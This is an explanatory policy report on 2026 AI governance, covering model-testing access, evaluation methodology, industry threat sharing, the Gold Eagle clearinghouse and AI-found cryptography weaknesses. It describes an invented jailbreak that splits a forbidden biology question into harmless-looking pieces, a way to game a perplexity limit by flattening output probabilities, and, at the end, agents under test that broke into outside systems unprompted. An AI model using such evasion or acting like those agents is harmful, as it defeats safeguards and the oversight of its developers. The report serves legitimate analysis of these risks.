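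John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, asked what the government proposes to do with a model it receives 30 days early under the June order. In ordinary software security, a researcher reports a particular flaw and the vendor repairs it, but early access to an entire model has no such obvious next step. Officials could use the model to find and fix security holes in government systems, which is useful but does not make the model safer.

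### The dispute over British access

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute. The model had relaxed safeguards, and only approved partners could use it. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), citing a *Financial Times* report, described it as the first Anthropic model that the institute had not tested before release. American testing organisations did get access. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) gave a similar account.

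This looked like Anthropic's own decision until 24 September, when Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan, their report traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

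A senior administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. The official said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" and that the models came from American companies. The government made no on-the-record statement to accompany these remarks. The White House did not reply to Bloomberg, and Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, said that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded.

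Anthropic said in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, acknowledged that his institute had not had access to the model.

The official's reason has some merit. A model that is very good at finding security holes could do a lot of damage if someone stole it before the owners of important systems had fixed those holes, and each additional organisation with access adds some risk. UK AISI's July incident would be a more specific reason for caution than the companies' nationality, but it is not the reason Stan reports.

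The claim that this was established policy is harder to accept. In 2024 the two institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet together, and Kelly found that UK AISI had seen every earlier Anthropic model before release. There may have been an unwritten rule that the Americans went first, but if so, it had not previously stopped the British from seeing models before release.

Having governments test models one after another could also leave the better-funded institute, UK AISI, unused. If the US government takes its full 30 days with a model and the company releases it the next day, UK AISI gets no time to test it before release, even though nobody has forbidden it to. The US government would then lose a free second opinion on cyber and biological risks.

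Both companies had reasons to comply, although formally this was only a request. In June the government had used export controls to cut off foreign users' access to two of Anthropic's models, so the company knew that officials could resort to force of law. Anthropic also could not cite a duty to Britain in reply, because its arrangement with UK AISI was voluntary.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had already reversed the policy, so American developers could again give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the White House. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which carried the Reuters account, said that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately commented. The public learned of both the request and its withdrawal from newspapers, and developers had no published rule to consult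 on either date.

Britain could reduce this uncertainty by asking each developer to commit in writing to a minimum period of access, and to disclose publicly when it releases a model without providing it. Britain still could not overrule the White House, but the institute would not have to wait for journalists to explain why it had not received a model.

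## Joint testing exercises and the search for repeatable measurements

The American and British institutes used different tasks to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hacking skills in 2024, so their differing results could both be right. But two competent teams can also give the same model the same test and get different scores. This is a problem for any company or government that wants to base a release decision on a score.

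### Why the same model gets different scores

A tester makes many choices that affect the score, such as how to word the prompt, how long the model may reason and which tools it can use. A model that could solve a problem by running a short program will do worse if it can't run code. The model itself can also vary, because some hosting companies compress the weights of open models to save money, which may make them perform worse.

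Model output is also partly random, so a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of single attempts. The chance that it fails ten independent attempts in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so it solves the task at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time. Two testers could therefore accurately report success rates of 20% and 89% for the same model and task, if one counts single attempts and the other counts sets of ten.

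| Success rate on a single attempt | Succeeds at least once in ten | Succeeds all ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | Almost never |
| 20% | 89% | Almost never |
| 90% | Almost always | 35% |

A hacker who can keep trying needs only one success, while a hospital that uses a model to check prescriptions needs it to be right every time.

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. A model that always solves one task in five and never solves the others also averages 20%, but its score would still be 20% after ten attempts. Readers therefore can't work out from an average how much repeated attempts would raise the score, unless the tester also publishes the results for each task.

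The choice of questions adds more uncertainty. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, which shows how much the score might change with a different set of similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better.

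The tester also has to decide which answers count as right. This is simple for arithmetic but harder when the question is whether a reply would help a criminal. Human graders are slow and expensive, so testers often use a second language model, called a judge, to grade the replies. The judge also makes mistakes, and makes more in some languages than in others.

### Three rounds of joint tests

Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. A year later they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. Its members have run three joint exercises, mainly to learn how to test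 AI systems.

| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models tested | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading, and questions in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, with extra runs by Japan and Australia | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Handling harmful requests in ten languages |
| July 2025, first part | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Two unnamed models | Agents faced with fraud and data leaks, in nine languages |
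| July 2025, second part | United Kingdom, EU AI Office, Australia | Two unnamed open models | Agents attempting 119 hacking challenges |

Other members translated prompts, graded answers or analysed results. The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise.

The first exercise used easy, well-known tests because the aim was to compare the testers. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples before each maths problem, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Yet the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, against 94.8% in the British test and 96.4% in the American one. When the teams shared their code and read the logs together, they found that they had set different limits on answer length and different rules for picking out the final answer. After they fixed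 these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, so about three-fifths of the errors it had first counted came from the test rather than the model.

On the reading test, scores ranged from 73.3% to 82.7%, and there was no bug to fix. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving its instructions. That extra work is appropriate for measuring the most a model can do, but not for measuring what ordinary users get. The teams concluded that future testers should discuss such choices beforehand and register their plans.

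In the second exercise, the members translated more than 6,000 prompts and compared an automated judge's marks with those of human graders, as Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The judge and the human graders disagreed on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. The average scores of the two models tested were only 11 percentage points apart, so the choice of grader could matter as much as the choice of model.

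When the judge accepted a harmful reply, it was most often because the reply began with a warning. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The judge passed this reply, but the human grader failed it.

Translation also caused problems. A prompt involving T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested copyright violation for the Canadian graders, because the poem's copyright expired in Canada in 2016.

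For the third exercise, the network used two judges instead of one and kept their marks off the human graders' main sheet. Graders noted invented content and faulty reasoning, as well as whether the model had passed. But the judges did worse than before. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, depending on the language, the better judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of the tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Agents are harder to grade because the judge has to follow a series of actions. People also disagreed with each other, for instance on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

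Judged by pass rates alone, one model would have seemed safer in Farsi than in English, because it appeared to leak less sensitive information. The Canadian team concluded that the model was just less competent in Farsi. It often failed to operate the translated tools, so it could not carry out the malicious instructions it received. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

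In the hacking tests, the teams changed one setting at a time. Rewording the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect on success, partly because the agents found workarounds, such as running Python from the command line. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, lowered one model's success rate and hardly affected the other's, though the report's results and summary are inconsistent about which model did worse. On around half of the 79 easier challenges, each model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others, so a single attempt would have been a poor measure of its ability.

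Doubling the agents' budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) brought almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues warned that this result might not hold for more capable models. The network's later guidance refers testers to UK AISI research in which bigger budgets did raise success rates on cyber tasks.

Mistakes by the testers caused some of the failures. The instructions for one challenge called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. A better agent might have found a way around these faults, but this kind of error is dangerous in a safety test because it makes a model look less capable than it is. Seah and colleagues recommend reading the transcripts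 to check that every task is possible, and trying out settings on a few tasks before the full run.

### Written guidance, and who follows it

Many of these lessons went into *Best Practice* (2026), which the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished in time for a July meeting in Seoul. *Best Practice* recommends that testers first write down why they are running a test and exactly which ability it measures. They should then record the model version, the company hosting it, the prompts, the settings, the scoring method and whether safeguards were on, and describe any attempt to get past those safeguards. They should also keep full logs from both the model and the automated judge, check a sample of the judge's marks against human ones, and report the margin of error.

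If a tester tries fifty prompts on the same questions and reports the best score, part of that score is luck. The network therefore suggests using most of the questions to improve the prompt and setting aside 20% to 30% for the final score. Testers should not look at the set-aside questions until they have finished adjusting the prompt.

The guidance covers only tests that software can run and grade automatically. It leaves out red-teaming, studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, most of the special problems of testing agents, and how to interpret the results. Companies need these to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold in their safety frameworks. Britain's AISI said in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the network would turn to agents next.

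The network built on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that CAISI released in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is for voluntary use by developers, buyers and outside testers. The public could comment until the end of March, and the network was still citing the draft in July. NIST has also published a statistical method for estimating uncertainty, which it demonstrated on 22 models and three benchmarks. A separate NIST programme, described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, tests models on questions that cannot have been in their training data, starting with models that handle images as well as text.

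No developer appears to have publicly committed to following either the NIST draft or the network's guidance, and no known contract requires it. The closest case is an agreement between CAISI and the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's purchasing agency. CAISI will choose benchmarks and test models before agencies use them, according to MeriTalk's *GSA NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership*. The agreement is between two public bodies and does not bind any company, but if the GSA started to demand CAISI's records from every seller, developers would have a commercial reason to keep them.

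An appendix to the safety chapter of the EU code goes further, requiring tests to be reproducible and to have results that hold outside the test. Signers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to these requirements, but the code gives them more freedom than the network's list does in how they show compliance.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of their outer safeguards to keep them from interfering with the tests.

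OpenAI's test of how often models make up facts shows why the scoring rule matters. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made more false statements. A tester who counts false statements will prefer the Claude models, while one who counts correct answers in the same transcripts may prefer OpenAI's.

Anthropic found that o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. Neither company presented the exercise as a precise ranking, since each knew its own models much better than its rival's. A company's tests also tend to reflect the faults it has already found in its own models, so the exchange was useful partly because a rival may test for different ones.

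### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a measure that would avoid most of these difficulties. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called for industry-wide limits on AI development with perplexity as a shared metric. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

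Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. To measure its perplexity, a tester takes text that already exists and looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives three consecutive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equal to that of a choice between four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

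The joint exercises show the appeal of measuring how well a model predicts text. The tester needs no tools, repeated attempts or judge, and two teams with the same model and text should get almost the same number. Models that predict text better also tend to be better at many other things. Companies would have to agree on a secret set of texts, because a model that had seen them in training would score too well. They would also have to adjust for differences in how models divide text into tokens, but both problems look solvable.

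Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with others on the problem. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding them for succeeding at tasks.

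His first point is strong. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. Tools and repeated attempts can also improve its performance a great deal. A model that solves a task 20% of the time in one attempt and 89% of the time in ten has the same perplexity in both cases.

A company trying to game a limit on capability would, unusually, want a worse score. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 90%. Its developer could adjust the output to lower this to 60% and spread the rest over other tokens. The measured perplexity for that token would rise from 1.1 to 1.7, but the model would still write the same text whenever it chose its most likely token. An inspector with access to the weights could probably detect this simple trick, but would be less likely to do so if the company did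 the measuring itself.

The effect on incentives is harder to deal with. If an agreement limited only perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, whose effects perplexity largely misses. Using perplexity as a limit would therefore make it a worse guide to capability.

The limits OpenAI suggests could be based only "partly" on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), a Bloomberg story. Companies could add tests of what finished models can do with tools, although these would bring back the arguments over how to prompt a model, how many attempts to allow and how to grade the results. They would also need such tests to decide where to set the limit, because a perplexity of 4 does not show whether a model can break into a bank's computer systems.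 Human performance is not a useful reference point either, because even small language models predict text better than people do.

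## Sharing warnings through the Frontier Model Forum and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse

A weakness that testers find in one company's model may well exist in its competitors' models too. The Frontier Model Forum runs a confidential exchange in which its six members can warn each other about such weaknesses. Since July 2026 the US government has run a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which handles flaws that people use AI to find in ordinary software, such as the programs that banks and power stations depend on.

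| | Frontier Model Forum exchange | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|
| Run by | A non-profit that leading AI developers support | The US Treasury, with other federal agencies |
| Began | March 2025 | July 2026 |
| Who can send a warning | Six member companies | Anyone |
| Subject | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous abilities of frontier models | Flaws in software |
| Known duty to act on a warning | None | None |
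| Known figures on results | None | None |

### What the Forum's members can share

The members signed their agreement after about a year of work by their experts and lawyers. It covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The first is weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data). The second is threats, meaning attempts to break into a model or tamper with it, along with clues about who is responsible. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, or to act without human control.

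The members needed lawyers because they compete for the same customers. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition, and private talks about unreleased products can easily look suspicious. If six companies told each other what their next models could do, they could coordinate release dates or prices. Even a joint promise to hold back a dangerous model could cause legal trouble, since customers would lose a product they might have bought.

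The agreement limits both what a company may send and what it may do with a warning it receives. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses. A recipient may use the information to test models, strengthen safeguards, repair its own systems, detect attackers and monitor for misuse. The recipient may also use it for safety research, plans for handling incidents, internal safety policies and training that closes a known safety gap.

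These limits also protect trade secrets. A company that reports a jailbreak may reveal something about how its filters work, and one that reports a dangerous capability reveals roughly how good its next model will be. But the limits are hard to enforce inside the company that receives the report. A safety engineer who learns that a competitor's unreleased model is excellent at finding software flaws may use that to prepare better tests. Her colleagues in product development may also hear about it and speed up their own release, and the competitor wouldn't know why.

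The agreement has not removed every legal doubt. On 4 June 2026, more than a year after members signed it, the Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee that companies needed clear guidance on what security information they can share under antitrust and export control law (Meserole, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

### A jailbreak passed from one company to another

The following case is invented but fits the published terms. A red-teamer at a company called Cedar finds that breaking a forbidden biology question into harmless-looking pieces gets it past the model's safeguards. Her colleagues repeat the technique to check that it was not a fluke. Cedar's lawyers confirm that the agreement covers the finding, and the team removes anything about customers or the design of Cedar's filters. Cedar then sends a description and a set of test prompts through the Forum's confidential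 channel.

A safety engineer at Willow, another member, tries the prompts on Willow's own model and finds that about a third of them work. Her team uses them to improve the filter, checks whether any users have already tried the method, and adds the prompts to the tests for every future model. The permitted uses cover all of this, but they would not cover an advertisement saying that Willow's model is harder to trick than Cedar's.

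If Cedar warns Willow before repairing its own model, people at five competitors will know about an unfixed flaw in Cedar's product, but waiting leaves Willow's model exposed for longer. Cedar could also decide the discovery is too embarrassing to share, or Willow could read the warning and do nothing. The Forum's public accounts describe no duty to fix a problem or to tell the sender what happened.

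The closest real example predates the agreement. Anthropic had published several jailbreaks, and the Frontier Model Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. It did the same with OpenAI's reports on people who misuse its models. Because this material was already public, the Forum mainly helped competitors notice it sooner. The Forum did not report whether anyone changed a model as a result.

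### What the exchange has achieved

Members of the Frontier Model Forum had started to exchange unpublished material by February 2026. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* mentions collections of jailbreaks, security weaknesses and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to write guidance and build test data for "dual-use" prompts, requests that either a student or an attacker might make. In May it called the first year's results "promising" and credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

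That is probably true, since six companies facing similar attacks can clearly learn from each other. But the Forum has not said how many warnings members sent or how quickly recipients acted, and it has not described any of the improvements. The public knows much more about CAISI's work with OpenAI, including the flaw, the product and the one-day repair. Without similar details from the Forum, outsiders can't tell whether all six companies contribute or some only read what the others send.

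The Forum could publish the number of warnings and the typical time to a fix without helping attackers. These figures would also help people who grade companies on their promises. Wang and colleagues had to rely on evidence that predated the agreement when they credited Forum members with sharing information.

The exchange's most obvious limit is its membership. The six members build many of the leading models, but xAI, Mistral and every Chinese developer are not members. A jailbreak that works on the members' models may also work on those companies' models. In February the Forum said it planned to try sharing with other frontier companies, and in May it was still working on that.

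Governments are not part of the exchange either. The Frontier Model Forum said in May that it was exploring "appropriate information sharing with government partners". Its members have their own channels to the US government, including the testing agreements with CAISI, but an official who hears from each company separately may not notice that three of them have found the same problem. Meserole also asked how agencies would treat sensitive information that companies give them voluntarily, and when they might have to make it public. Companies have good reason to want answers before they tell an agency about a weakness they haven't fixed.

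### Using the exchange against model copying

The best-known use of the exchange protects the companies' business as well as the public. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which cited people familiar with the matter.

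In this method, called distillation, a developer asks a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies often do this with their own models, but the American developers' terms of service forbid distilling their models to build a competing product. In Senate testimony that month, Toner (2026) said Anthropic had linked over 24,000 accounts and 16 million interactions to three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

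That comes to fewer than 700 interactions per account, which a busy customer could easily reach, so a company has to spot the pattern across many accounts. A copier that one company blocks can also move to another. If Anthropic tells Google which signs identified the accounts, Google can look for them too.

The safety argument for this cooperation is that distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole warned that if the copier releases its model openly, anyone can misuse those abilities without being blocked by a developer's filters. He thought efforts to protect critical infrastructure would fail unless they also dealt with distillation.

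The commercial motive is just as clear, because the copies compete with the originals, often at a lower price. This makes the antitrust question more serious than it is for jailbreaks. Three of the largest companies in a market are working together against smaller rivals, and even if their reasons are good, the permitted uses cover only safety and security. Meserole said that guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable".

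There is no public evidence yet of how much copying the cooperation has stopped. The cooperation may also make the exchange harder to expand. Chinese developers release some of the most capable models that anyone can download, so a warning about a biological risk would be very useful to them, but they are unlikely to join a body whose members use it to track them.

### How Gold Eagle handles a software flaw

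Meserole advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels instead of creating entirely new ones. Two days before Meserole testified, President Trump had ordered the creation of an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in Executive Order 14409. The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, the Treasury manages it with contributions from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

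The clearinghouse is meant to handle the large number of software flaws that people now find using AI. Suppose a researcher asks a model to check a free logging tool, and the model finds a flaw that would let an attacker take over any computer running it. Many commercial products include free code like this, and few of their makers keep a record of it. When hackers attacked the logging tool Log4j in 2021, government and industry needed months to find and repair the affected products.

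The researcher reports the flaw through VINCE, a website that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs. According to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, anyone can send a report. The researcher can stay anonymous, or leave contact details and join the discussion with the software's makers.

Automated tools then look for duplicate reports and help confirm that each flaw is real. Removing duplicates saves effort if many people have described the same flaw in different ways. The system ranks the reports and passes them to the institute's CERT Coordination Center, whose analysts have long worked with software makers on repairs. A White House official told The Record (*Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*) that government and industry engineers decide together what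 to fix first.

The software's makers still have to produce a patch, and its users have to install it. Gold Eagle can tell them which patches are urgent, but it mainly coordinates and does not direct companies to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). At the launch, officials were still building a way to share details of unpatched flaws without leaking them.

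Gold Eagle also looks for flaws itself, using frontier models such as Anthropic's Mythos, and tries to stop federal agencies from scanning the same software twice.

### Doubts about capacity and value

The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving reports and ranking them. It did not say how many, and no public count of confirmed flaws or finished patches appears to have followed. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that it was still unclear how much the programme would achieve. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, urged the government to record a baseline at once, "or nobody will ever know if this helped".

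Moussouris saw value in a body that checks reports before they reach overworked volunteers, but doubted that the CERT Coordination Center had enough analysts. She warned that without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months. Attackers using AI can sometimes work out how to exploit a newly discovered flaw within minutes, and the security firm Mandiant said in March that patches lagged behind exploits by seven days on average.

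The clearinghouse may also miss most of the flaws researchers find. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, expected researchers to keep reporting flaws to the software's makers first and to use Gold Eagle when a problem needed national coordination. He thought the government could help most by telling people about flaws and what to do about them. Unlike a small water company, officials know which industries foreign hackers are targeting.

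Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in. He thought private companies were already doing the job well, and Congress had given the public part of it to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which the administration had since cut back. Both men have a commercial interest in the question. Corridor sells security for AI-written code, and Chainguard launched its own coordination project, Athena, while IBM, Red Hat and the Linux Foundation have started others. But Moussouris shared the worry about leadership, because researchers have spent decades building trust with the CERT Coordination Center and have no such relationship with the Treasury.

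A central store of unpatched flaws is also an attractive target, because a single break-in could expose flaws that an attacker would otherwise have to steal from many separate projects. The Forum's exchange carries the same risk on a smaller scale, since its collections of jailbreaks would be just as useful to an attacker.

### Open questions for companies that report

Lawyers began advising clients on Gold Eagle within weeks, mostly by pointing out what the government had not explained. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists as unanswered which companies will take part, how officials will choose the software to test, and whether anyone must commit to writing or installing a patch. It also lists how long participants will keep a finding among themselves, and whether a software company may warn its own customers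 in the meantime. Steptoe's lawyers, by contrast, expected the flaws, along with suggested fixes, to appear publicly on VINCE.

Attackers can use details of a flaw that are published before most users have installed the patch, but if participants keep a finding private for long, companies outside the programme remain exposed without knowing it.

Reporting a flaw can also create evidence against the company that reports it. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that banks could expose themselves to regulators or lawsuits by sending flaws to Gold Eagle. If a bank reports a flaw in its payment system in January, plans to repair it in April, and is hacked through it in March, the report proves that the bank knew about the flaw. Banks may be especially wary of a programme under the Treasury, which also houses the regulator of national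 banks.

Companies that send a flaw to Gold Eagle must still report active attacks through the existing incident channels, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). The firm advises companies to check which legal protections apply before they take part. The main protection is a federal law that was about to expire when the firm wrote.

### A legal shield that runs out on 11 December

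The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that voluntarily share information about cyber threats with the government or with each other. It limits their liability for sharing and gives them some protection from regulators and antitrust claims. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* adds that shared information is exempt from public records requests and that companies do not lose legal privilege by sharing.

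Congress has repeatedly extended the law for short periods, with occasional lapses. A spending bill in February 2026 renewed it until 30 September. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warned that the short renewals made it hard for companies to plan. Another stopgap bill then extended the law to 11 December, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). The law was therefore still in force in early December, with less than a week left before it expired.

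The main obstacle to a longer renewal is in the Senate. Roll Call reported in October that Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insists that the renewal include a provision on speech (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). In November, banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to extend the law to 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). They want to add the extension to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

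A White House official said at Gold Eagle's launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law. Industry groups warn that companies would share less if it lapsed. Both want the law renewed, but their predictions are plausible because doubt about the protection is enough for a company's lawyers to advise against sending a report. The government could put some protections into Gold Eagle's terms of participation, but a contract with the Treasury might not stop a customer from suing.

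Even a permanent renewal of the law would leave gaps. The law protects a bank when it shares a flaw, but that may be little help if the bank is in court for taking three months to repair it. The law is also about cyber threats, so it may well cover a warning between Forum members that hackers are trying to steal a model's weights, but it is a poor fit for a warning that a model can help someone grow a pathogen. For warnings about pathogens, the members depend mostly on the limits they wrote into their own agreement.

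### The cryptography findings

Late in 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic who were testing unreleased models separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Neither exchange was designed for this kind of discovery. Cryptography keeps passwords, payments and messages secret by relying on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in any useful time. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so no software company can fix them with a patch. Everyone who uses the affected methods has to switch to others.

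AI had already helped find weaknesses of this kind. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The company published both attacks because neither affected any system in use. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) pointed out that others could easily check the HAWK attack by running the code to see whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result was harder to check because it only made an attack faster.

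The companies handled the later findings very differently, reporting them to the US government and consulting it closely on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) publicly advised moving immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. They rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. The next day OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other technology companies backed the government's call, according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

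The public had been told to hurry but not exactly why. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. *The New York Times* also reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement confirming the weaknesses. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to the new methods in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models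 from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The statement does not mention the reported request to pause, and the companies did not announce a pause. They defended their testing as best practice because it shows what a model can do before release and gives defenders time to act. The government may still have privately persuaded them to test less. The public learned of the request to pause from a newspaper, as it did with the request to keep new models from British testers.

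By withholding their attack methods, the companies have also made their reassurance hard to check. Outside cryptographers cannot run the attacks, as they could with HAWK, so they have to rely on two companies and a government that agreed beforehand on what to disclose. This secrecy is easier to justify than most because almost everyone still uses the old encryption. But a hospital deciding whether to pay for new encryption this year or in 2029 would want to know which encryption methods are weak and by how much.

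Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argued in *Fortune* on 4 December for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. She argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The joint statement cites her argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

The timing supports her. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, and in UK AISI's tests, the best open models were well under a year behind closed ones on cyber tasks. If that gap also applies to cryptography, somebody else could find the weaknesses before OpenAI and Anthropic have finished replacing their own systems, and most organisations will take longer than those two.

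The NSA's reported request still has some merit. Every weakness that researchers find before the world has switched is another secret that a thief could steal or an employee could leak. A small team would find fewer weaknesses and could guard them better. However, the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it is not a neutral judge of who should hold such secrets.

Goldwasser's argument is strongest where a safe replacement already exists, because defenders can act on a warning immediately. Research also shows which replacements are safe. HAWK, for example, was designed to withstand quantum computers, and Anthropic's researchers found its weakness before anyone depended on it.

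## The 2026 hacking incidents involving AI companies' own agents, and how they were reported

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Nobody had told the agents to attack those organisations. Meta and UK AISI announced serious containment failures the same summer, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). No American reporting law clearly covered any of this, so the incidents show what companies disclose when the choice is mostly theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic later had similar freedom in deciding what to tell the public about their cryptography findings.

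### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

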